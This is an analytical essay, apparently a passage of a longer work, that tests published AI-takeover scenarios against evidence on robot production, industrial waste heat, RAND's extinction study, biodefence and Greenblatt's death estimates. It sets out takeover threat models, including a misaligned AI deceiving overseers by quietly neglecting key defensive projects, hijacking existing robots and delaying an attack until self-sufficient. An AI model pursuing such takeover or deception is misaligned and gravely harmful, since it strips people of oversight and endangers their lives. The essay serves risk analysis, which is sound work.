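Stories about AI rule can't show how long the surviving humans will live, because the stories end while those humans are still alive. The last year Clymer gives is 2031, followed by an undated period in the domes. Some of the people there think humanity will live forever, but he offers no argument that they are right. The AI Futures Project follows its survivors for some decades.

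These stories don't show whether humans survive indefinitely or eventually die out. A reader who assumes a later extinction needs to give a reason for it, such as a change in the AI's values or a new rival.

Humans can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk of extinction keeps falling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people under AI rule face a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Their chance of surviving is 74% over 300 years, 37% over 1,000 years and almost zero over 10,000 years. If the risk is instead 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that, their chance of surviving 300 years is 83% and their chance of surviving forever is about 81%. These two futures would look much the same under Greenblatt's 300-year limit.

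The risk might fall over time because keeping people alive would take a smaller share of the AI's output. If the domes took 1% of U3's output in 2031 and that output doubled every year, they would take about 0.001% ten years later. An AI that was willing to give up 1% at the start would find it easier to maintain the domes every year, provided that its values stayed the same. Tegmark treats keeping those values as a separate problem. In Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), he said that researchers need to work out how machines can understand human goals, adopt them, and keep them. U3 adopted a little human morality by accident. To keep it for thousands of years, U3 would have to want to keep it and work out how to do so.

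Humanity could also die out from low birth rates under an AI that never harmed anyone. Tegmark thinks this might take a few thousand years. To keep humanity going indefinitely, the AI would eventually have to persuade people to have more children, or raise children itself.

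## When robots could replace workers and when industry would crowd people out

An AI needs some human workers until robots can replace them. After that, people could still die as a side effect if AI-run industry keeps growing until its heat or land use leaves them nowhere to live. The dates in the scenarios therefore depend on estimates of how fast robots could multiply and how much industry Earth could hold before the industry killed people.

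### Ten years or fifty

Ajeya Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who covers robotics in his newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated her in the interview with Collier. He gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software in parallel, and that AI becomes much more intelligent in general. Lee bases his mostly on how slowly robots have spread. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although Lee can't name any major breakthrough that was missing. He suspects mundane reasons such as reliability, maintenance and thin profits.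 Once someone builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired copies.

This is good evidence about companies that people run on ordinary budgets, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence with trillions of dollars to spend, which could build delivery robots at a loss if it wanted them. Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly a superintelligence could invent new technology. Cotra doesn't think anyone can rule out an AI that skips humanoid robots and goes straight to tiny self-replicating machines, while Lee thinks this could take decades.

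### Hands and repairs

Humanoid robots are already on sale, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is bad software. If she is right, every existing robot could start working as soon as someone installed a good enough AI model. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

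Collier brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. A common reply is that robots could combine other sensors, as driverless cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes a new robot hand with touch sensing over its whole surface, from a spin-off company that has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands. These are the company's own claims, and they don't show that the hand can do an electrician's job.

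Dexterous hands may matter less than this argument suggests. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

Lee's argument about repair is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and can heal a cut finger. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra asked whether extrapolation would be right if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing, where costs fall predictably with experience, but not for reliability. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take them to reach 99.99%.

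Factories that make 100 million robots a year can sustain a workforce of a billion if each robot lasts ten years, but only about two million if each wears out after a week. A forecast of robot production is therefore of little use without a forecast of how long the robots last. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers want 99.99% reliability, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. The robot maker Agility has reached that level in some specific applications, but not with a robot that does many different jobs.

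### How many people an AI would still need

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replies that companies will probably have trained AI on this knowledge by then, since demand for chips exceeds supply and automation would help expand production. She also expects AI to be good at learning unfamiliar jobs by reading textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automating a chip factory would be so profitable, because most of the routine work is probably automated already. Collier points out that companies also have much less reason to train AI on the thousands of obscure components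 further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to deal with those.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls. She thinks it might fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee doubts this because the leftover tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. If a million sites each need one person on call, the AI needs a million people, however little each one works.

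The number of human workers an AI still needs affects how many people it could kill before it was self-sufficient. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, it could rely on a small group of volunteers or people it had coerced. It could then kill almost everyone before robots had replaced every worker. If Lee is right, the AI would have to keep at least a million people alive, and possibly hundreds of millions, along with whoever grows their food.

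Lee accepts that AI could run a society much earlier if people were willing to wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it told them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI that took secure control at that stage would need human workers for at least another ten years.

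### Robots in 2026

Counts of humanoid robots vary. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sold that year, but left out consumer and military robots (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*).

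Production has grown quickly since then. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026. One research firm put worldwide shipments at 19,100 and another, Counterpoint, put them at more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the year so far, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The total for 2026 will probably be above 50,000. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks too high, since it would require about 52,000 shipments in the last three months.

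Lee told Collier that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That sign has started to appear, as Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier. But most of the growth comes from robots that greet and guide visitors in places such as theme parks and shops. Robots in factories and warehouses are still mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Carmakers had single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants, and many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to researchers or to companies collecting training data. The production figures therefore support Cotra's view, but there is very little evidence so far that humanoids are replacing workers.

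Ordinary industrial robots, which are mostly arms fixed to a factory floor, are far more common and useful. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million in use in 2025 and more than 600,000 new installations that year. The federation expects installations to grow by about 7% a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). At that rate, annual installations would double in about ten years. This fits the future Lee describes, in which a cheap specialised machine does nearly all of a job and a person carries the parts to it.

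### Thirteen doublings

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts from an output of perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, at about $100,000 each. Reaching 100 million a year would require a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year or under seven at two. Starting from 50,000 a year, roughly the 2026 level, it would take 11 doublings, or 11 years at one doubling a year and five and a half at two.

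Robots would get cheaper as production grew. Todd uses solar energy as a guide, where costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would cost about $5,500 after 13 doublings. If costs fell by only 5% per doubling, the low end of his range for other industries, it would still cost about $51,000.

Humanoid production has been doubling about every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn against extending that trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière instead looked at what would limit production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

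The time it takes to build factories is one limit on how quickly robots could replace workers. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost doesn't matter. In Western countries, building a factory usually takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Those factories would employ only 40,000 to 120,000 people, so nearly all the human workers an AI needed would be elsewhere in the supply chain.

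The other limit is reducers, the precision gears that let a small fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world's current output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them were used for that. This is a problem for Carl Shulman's estimate that the car industry's machinery could make a billion robots, because he compares cars and robots by weight, and a car doesn't have dozens of precision joints.

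Denain and Rivière suppose that demand for humanoid robots explodes at the end of 2027. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year three years later, and that 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that people run the whole effort and that robots don't help build more robots. An AI takeover scenario usually drops both assumptions, so these figures are a rough baseline that its robot production would have to exceed.

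Some people expect superintelligence to speed up robot production enormously. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up*, the LessWrong copy of Todd's post, guesses that output would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 50,000 a year, output would have to double about every three and a half weeks, but even the fastest new factory takes months to build.

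### Could a robot economy double in a year?

A robot economy doesn't need human workers to build its factories, so it might grow faster than any human industry. *AI 2027* supports its doubling time of about a year by comparing a robot economy with a car factory, which takes less than a year to produce cars that weigh about as much as the factory itself. If robots ran the factory and it built more factories instead of cars, it might copy itself about as quickly. The comparison is a bit crude, because a tonne of chip-making equipment is much harder to produce than a tonne of car. It also leaves out the steelworks, mines and power stations that supply the factory.

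Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give a more careful argument in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought. They expect three phases. AI first directs human workers through phones and sensors. Robots then replace those workers and build more robots. Finally, microscopic machines do the building.

In the first phase, AI would direct human workers, which could greatly increase production before capable robots exist. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could make the average manual worker about twice as productive and that better-run companies would triple output on top of that. Office workers who lost their jobs and took up manual work could double the manual labour force. These gains multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about ten, or more than three doublings. The estimate looks optimistic, since it assumes that materials and machines keep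 up with the workers. But if it is even half right, people would be most valuable to an AI in the years just after it learned to direct them.

For the robot phase, they make two estimates of the doubling time:

- In 2022, American manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, it would have taken about two years to double the stock. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could speed this up by a factor of two to four, while slow factory construction would work against it. They settle on about a year or less.
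- An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do work worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would be expensive, so they lengthen this to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would do the engineering almost for free.

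They trust the first method more, but it leaves out power stations and mines, because manufacturers buy their electricity and raw materials from other companies. A self-sufficient AI would have to double those too. They need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output, so including them would probably lengthen the doubling time.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* makes a similar argument, in which a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks by replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour. This explains why people would want to buy such robots, but it doesn't mean anyone could build a second robot factory in six weeks. The wage would also fall as robots became common.

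Davidson and Hadshar's work is rough, as they acknowledge. Their main text puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year", while the supporting appendix ends with "a few years". *AI 2027* cites an earlier Forethought report on the same subject and says it basically agrees, so its figure of one year isn't independent support for theirs. A doubling time of one to three years seems fair for a robot economy that uses roughly today's manufacturing technology.

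Growth could then speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, because robots become cheaper to make. They base this range on the experience of other industries. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Thirteen doublings would then take less than six years instead of 13. But the same formula makes the robot population infinite after six years, so it must fail at some point. In their most aggressive version, the number of robots ends up doubling in less than a second.

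They use biology to estimate a more sensible limit on how fast industry could grow. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, so they think a doubling time of days or weeks may eventually be possible. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, the LessWrong copy of the note, objects that evolution didn't necessarily find the fastest possible design, so a superintelligence could do better. The objection is fair as a point about ultimate limits, but it doesn't help much with the first few years, because industry would have to build things like chip factories, while fruit flies grow on food that already exists.

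### When industry would overheat Earth

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Spread evenly over Earth's surface of about 510 million square kilometres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, which hardly affects the climate. Ten doublings would multiply energy use by 1,024, to about 20,000 terawatts, or 40 watts per square metre.

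For comparison, humans now add a forcing of about 3 watts per square metre, mainly through greenhouse gases. (Forcing is the change in Earth's energy balance before the planet warms in response.) Waste heat would pass that level between the sixth and seventh doublings, and after ten it would be about 13 times that level.

| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Waste heat, watts per square metre | Solar panels that would supply it |
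|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.5 million km² |
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 16 million km² |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | 64 million km² |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 128 million km² |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 512 million km² |

If nothing else changed, 40 watts per square metre would warm Earth by about 12°C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would raise this to about 30°C by today's estimates, which are unreliable that far from present conditions. Even 12°C would make summers deadly across much of the populated world for anyone without air conditioning. Some people near the poles might survive, so ten doublings would probably cause mass death but not, on their own, extinction.

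Davidson and Hadshar suggest that Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun, which they put at 200,000 terawatts. But people would be in serious trouble if Earth produced even a tenth of that.

The calculation leaves out several things. The oceans would delay the warming. At 40 watts per square metre, it would take almost three months to warm the top 70 metres of water by one degree, so the full effect would lag the energy use by years. An AI might also learn to produce more with each unit of energy, so industry could double without doubling its heat. It could move factories into space or shade the planet, particularly if its own machines worked better in the cold. Burning fossil fuels would add greenhouse warming to the direct heat.

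The energy source makes the biggest difference. Fusion, nuclear power and fossil fuels add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels add much less because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up space. A panel that turns 20% of average sunlight into electricity yields about 40 watts per square metre, so supplying 20,000 terawatts would mean covering the entire planet, including the oceans. After five doublings, the panels would need an area about the size of all the world's cropland. An AI could start with deserts, but after eight doublings the panels would cover most of the world's land.

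A solar-powered industry would therefore take people's farmland before it overheated them, while a fusion-powered one could overheat them and leave much of the land empty. If industry started at today's size and doubled every year, land would start to run out after five to eight years and the heat would become deadly after roughly eight to ten. If growth sped up as in the earlier example, both would happen within about five and a half years. A robot economy that began at 1% of today's energy use would need almost seven more doublings to catch up with the human one.

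### Checking the scenarios

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028, which is too fast if the robots are humanoids. Denain and Rivière extrapolate to about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, so production would have to grow 60-fold in the next year. In the fastest wartime expansion they list, American production of synthetic rubber grew less than fivefold a year. Superintelligent planning might beat that record, but a year leaves time for only one or two rounds of factory building. A million a month is easier to believe if it includes simpler machines, since the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

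The gap of two and a half years between lost control and death in that scenario is more plausible. If Cotra is right that AI needs tens of millions of people, the roughly 32 million robots Consensus-1 would have by mid-2030 could be enough to replace them. They could also be too few, because she was guessing at the workforce behind today's AI, and Consensus-1 runs a much larger industry. With the slower build-up that Denain and Rivière find plausible, making that many robots would take four or five years, so a gap of about five years would be easier to defend.

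In *AI 2027*, the robot economy has also filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030, but the scenario's own growth rate is too slow for that. Even if the robot economy was as large as the whole human economy at the end of 2028, which is generous, and doubled every eight months, it would use less than 100 terawatts by mid-2030. Solar panels supplying that much power would cover about 2.4 million square kilometres, less than 1% of the ocean. The waste heat would be about 0.2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Consensus-1 might still want people's land because of its location, but it wouldn't be short of space, and people wouldn't be about to die of heat.

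Clymer's U3, which keeps survivors as workers until robots outnumber them in 2031, has a harder task. His story has about 8,000 humanoids in August 2026, but the real number was higher, probably more than 40,000. If that number doubled every year, 40,000 robots would become about 1.3 million in five years, which would be enough only if U3 had fewer than about a million workers. Growth may be even slower, because U3 has destroyed the human economy, which the zones in *AI 2027* buy from. Five years therefore looks too short for U3 to replace a large workforce, though it might be enough to replace a small one.

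Robots arrive much too early in Critch and Tsimerman's story of starvation. In the story, humanoid robots make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities in 2027. If two billion people live in big cities, that is about 40 million robots, several hundred times as many as the world had in 2026. Farming could still end in the way they describe, but the process would have to start later.

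Sable's last step can't be dated from robot figures, because Sable stops needing humanoids once it has molecular factories. But the figures do show how much the story relies on those factories. Sable's humanoid production starts only about a year before it becomes a superintelligence, which is barely enough time to build and fill one generation of plants. Without new technology, boiling the oceans, as SuperSummary describes, would take even longer. At 20,000 terawatts it would take more than 5,000 years, and people would die of the heat long before the water was gone.

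If Lee's median is right, all the scenarios that rely on ordinary robots allow far too little time. An AI that took secure control in 2030 and couldn't invent a shortcut would still need human workers in the 2070s, and most of the adults alive at the takeover would die of old age before it stopped needing them.

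## Whether an attack could kill everyone

Every story of sudden death, from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay to the race ending of *AI 2027*, assumes that an AI could kill everyone once it decided to. But eight billion people live in very different places, including remote islands, polar stations and ships at sea. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill all of them. Predicting extinction is a much stronger claim than predicting a very large disaster, because it requires explaining why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere.

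### RAND's three threats

RAND, an American research organisation, looked for such an explanation in its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as success.

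The team studied nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and some people would probably survive the nuclear winter.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He believes an AI could probably kill an even larger share. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them some other way. The team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see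 if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

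This last result doesn't support the scenarios in which everyone dies suddenly, because the oceans take years to warm. People would notice the rising temperatures long before the heat killed them, and could try to find and stop the source. Nuclear war could kill billions of people much faster, but RAND expects it to leave survivors. Of the three threats, only disease, the one on which RAND couldn't reach a firm conclusion, might be both fast enough and deadly enough.

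An AI could also combine methods, as RAND thinks a capable adversary might, so that no single method would have to kill nearly everyone. But the people most likely to survive one attack, such as those on remote islands, would often be the most likely to survive another. Two attacks that each spared 1% of people would therefore spare more than the one person in 10,000 expected if survival were random.

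Forecasters also see a wide gap between a terrible pandemic and extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses answers from a forecasting tournament to calculate the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic would lead to extinction if one happened. The result is 0.2% for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and 3.9% for experts in the subject. The tournament counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. These figures cover engineered pandemics in general, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence that designs a disease to kill everyone and then looks for survivors. The twentyfold difference between the two groups also suggests that neither had much evidence.

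### Why the AI has to outlast its victims

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

The first of these follows from RAND's finding that none of its three scenarios could cause extinction by accident. That finding doesn't extend to threats RAND didn't study. In Critch's Production Web, for example, companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen without anyone wanting people dead.

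The fourth is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficiency, but RAND gives a different reason for it. Cotra argues that an AI that killed its workers too early would stop running without them. RAND argues that such an AI would fail to kill everyone, because once enough people had died, the power stations and data centres would almost certainly shut down while isolated communities were still alive.

This matters for the exception that AI Impacts allowed, an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. Such an AI has no reason to protect its power supply for its own sake, so it could attack years before robots were ready. But it would probably stop working while hundreds of thousands of people were still alive. To kill everyone, it would have to keep running long enough to find the survivors, even if it didn't need to run afterwards.

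That requires less than full self-sufficiency. An AI that needed to run for only a few more years could rely on stockpiled chips and solar panels instead of building a chip factory. It would still need machines that could travel and a way to repair them.

### What survivors do to the timing

An AI that intends to kill every human therefore has a reason to build its industry before it attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack leaves 800,000 people alive in 20,000 groups of 40. An AI with enough machines to find ten groups a week would need about 38 years to find them all, while one that could find a thousand a week would need 20 weeks. Most people would die on the same day in both cases, but extinction would come almost four decades later in the first.

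The AI might not have to build all of the machines itself. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that people already use millions of robots, including drones, self-driving cars and household machines, and that many of them could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. This could shorten the wait, but probably not by much, because most of these machines work in towns, near roads and charging points, while most survivors of a global attack would be elsewhere. Vermeer and colleagues are concerned with attacks on the United States, and hijacked machines would be far more useful for paralysing a country than for finding the last people on a remote island.

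The argument for building first also assumes that leaving anyone alive would be too dangerous for the AI. A reader called Viliam disputes this in a LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, arguing that a few people hiding underground for decades couldn't build technology to match the AI's without being noticed, so the AI has no need to hurry. Population growth wouldn't help them much either. At 2% a year, the 800,000 survivors would number about 1.2 million after 20 years.

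Some survivors would be much more dangerous to the AI than others. A nuclear-armed submarine is as hard to find as an island village, and its crew could destroy several data centres on the first day. But a submarine carries only a few months' food. An AI that could withstand retaliation for that long, perhaps by spreading its computers across many hidden sites, could then ignore nearly everyone who was left.

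Scattered survivors can therefore make an attack come later or earlier, depending on what the AI wants. An AI that wants every human dead soon after the attack has to wait for a large robot industry, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*. An AI that only wants to be safe from people can strike much earlier and leave the survivors for later, if it can keep its own machines running. In a story like Clymer's, where 3% of humanity outlives the attack, most people die early and extinction follows decades later, if at all. Extinction might not require another attack, because RAND expects a small, impoverished population to be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

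### Better weapons, better defences

RAND's doubts rest mainly on how many people there are and how far apart they live. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses instead on defences. In a July 2025 essay, he accepts the timeline of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument but criticises its ending. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people face a biological attack in 2030 with roughly the defences they have today.

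Buterin thinks several measures together could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. In his example, cleaner indoor air cuts it by a factor of 4, constant testing by a factor of 3 because infected people isolate at once, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing. The factors are rough guesses for existing diseases, and they assume most buildings have the equipment.

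He expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous. He aims to make an attack highly likely to fail at least partly. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose from a failed attack, so it might never try one.

For people to survive an attack, three conditions have to hold. Local authorities must run physical security, and the AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. It also must not control public opinion so completely that nobody prepares. Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on choices that governments make over the next few years. He disagrees with the common view that the other two can't be met. He expects software developers to use AI to find flaws in their programs before release, and he wants people to have their own AI to check what they are told. It would be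 slightly weaker than the AI trying to persuade them, but it would act in their interests.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay and answered it point by point. He suspects a real conflict would be messier than the one in his scenario, which he and his co-authors had to keep short and simple. He also agrees that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular kind of attack if it prepared carefully. But in the race ending of *AI 2027*, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal AI that Buterin wants everyone to have doesn't exist, and a misaligned AI designs the air filters, the sensors and the software.

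### Who controls the defences

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree much more about who would control the defences than about whether they would work. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors and filters in people's buildings. In *AI 2027* the second-strongest AI is China's DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned and has already made a deal with the strongest.

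If defences outside the AI's control could defeat it, the AI wouldn't yet have secure control. Buterin's argument therefore mostly concerns when the AI gains secure control, and only indirectly how long people live afterwards. *AI 2027* puts the loss of control in December 2027, before most of the advanced medicine exists, and after that the AI can decide which defences people get.

The AI would have to hold back some defensive projects without arousing suspicion. In reply to Kokotajlo, Tom Davidson suggested a test in which the company's staff ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts think of an excellent project that the AI left out, that is some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo thinks the AI could fund plenty of impressive projects, neglect the few that would stop it, and rely on people to disagree about what the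 gaps meant. He compares this with OpenAI, which he says could do more to prevent a concentration of power, though people don't agree that its failure to do so proves bad intentions.

Davidson's test would take few resources, and a company that still suspected its AI could learn something from it. Kokotajlo accepts that a company whose staff all distrusted the AI would be in a different position. By 2028 in his scenario, though, the company's leaders trust Agent-5 and worry about competitors, terrorists and China instead. The test would be far more useful before they trusted Agent-5.

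Buterin's argument also depends on someone building the defences in time. Yudkowsky, who commented before reading the essay, asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. This is only one example, but fair evidence that a defence can be possible without anyone building it.

It is less clear how far behind a friendly AI could be. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be fatal, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its work. Davidson replies that physical equipment takes years to install anyway, so six months shouldn't matter much. The dates in *AI 2027* give him some support, since about two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the attack. A friendly AI that started six months late would still have two years to fit filters, but it would have to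 stay independent for that time. The race ending doesn't cover what happens to OpenBrain's American rivals. Kokotajlo explains only in the comments that he imagines them merging with OpenBrain or going under, and much of the case against Buterin depends on this step.

Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, though he doubts that any of them would have an aligned AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, most people survive because a mostly loyal AI is only a month behind the leader.

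### Ending resistance with fewer deaths

Even a successful defence against the first strike might not save people for long. In Kokotajlo's example, France's power grid might withstand a superintelligent hacker, but France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Tens of millions of French people could still be alive when their country lost the war.

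In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory similarly argues against RAND that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people.

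Rotterdam is a favourable case for this argument because the Dutch army had already been fighting a much stronger enemy for five days. Even then, the government carried on the war from London until its allies freed the country in 1945. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the same war, roughly one in seven, and still won. How many deaths it takes to end resistance depends heavily on whether people can still fight and think that fighting could work. An AI would also have to end resistance everywhere, since any country it left alone could help the others.

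But an AI might not need to kill anyone to take over. In Shulman's account, people discover that they have lost when their automated army ignores an order. Governments also need working networks to organise a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a crisis with uncontrolled AI agents. Participants thought a successful response would depend on preparation, particularly resilient infrastructure, fast analysis of the AI and the cyberattack, and a detailed plan. A government without any of these might be unable to organise resistance even if almost all of its citizens were unhurt.

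One reader objected that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND asked only whether an AI could kill everyone. This is true, and the Observatory's argument doesn't make it any easier to kill eight billion people with a single attack. But an AI that had ended organised resistance wouldn't need to do it in one attack. It could spend as long as it liked building robots, and isolated villages wouldn't stop it, because nobody could use the delay to fight back. The Observatory argues that the AI could then kill everyone by any means and over any timespan, if that were its goal at all.

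## Whether an AI in secure control would spare people

An AI that had ended organised resistance could take its time killing the survivors, or let them live. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive at an AI takeover to die because of it, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He originally wrote the notes to explain why his figures were much higher than someone else's, but he also finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

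### Three causes of death

An AI might kill people because it helps the AI win, or helps it keep power afterwards. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI has more reason to do this, since it would otherwise struggle to be confident of winning. He guesses that these causes, including failed takeover attempts by other AIs, kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He doesn't put the figure higher partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Readers objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want people to rule over. Greenblatt accepts that mass killing might help an AI more than it helps a general, but he still thinks the comparison is some evidence.

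Industrial expansion could also kill people as a side effect. Greenblatt gives this a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction.

The remaining cause is an AI's active wish to kill people or do something as bad to them. AI systems learn from data full of humans, so a misaligned AI could develop strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones. He gives this cause an 8% chance of leading to many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

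| Cause | Chance of extinction | Average share killed if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining or keeping power | 5% | 21% |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 16% |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 3% |
| All causes, as Greenblatt rounds them | about 25% | about 35% |

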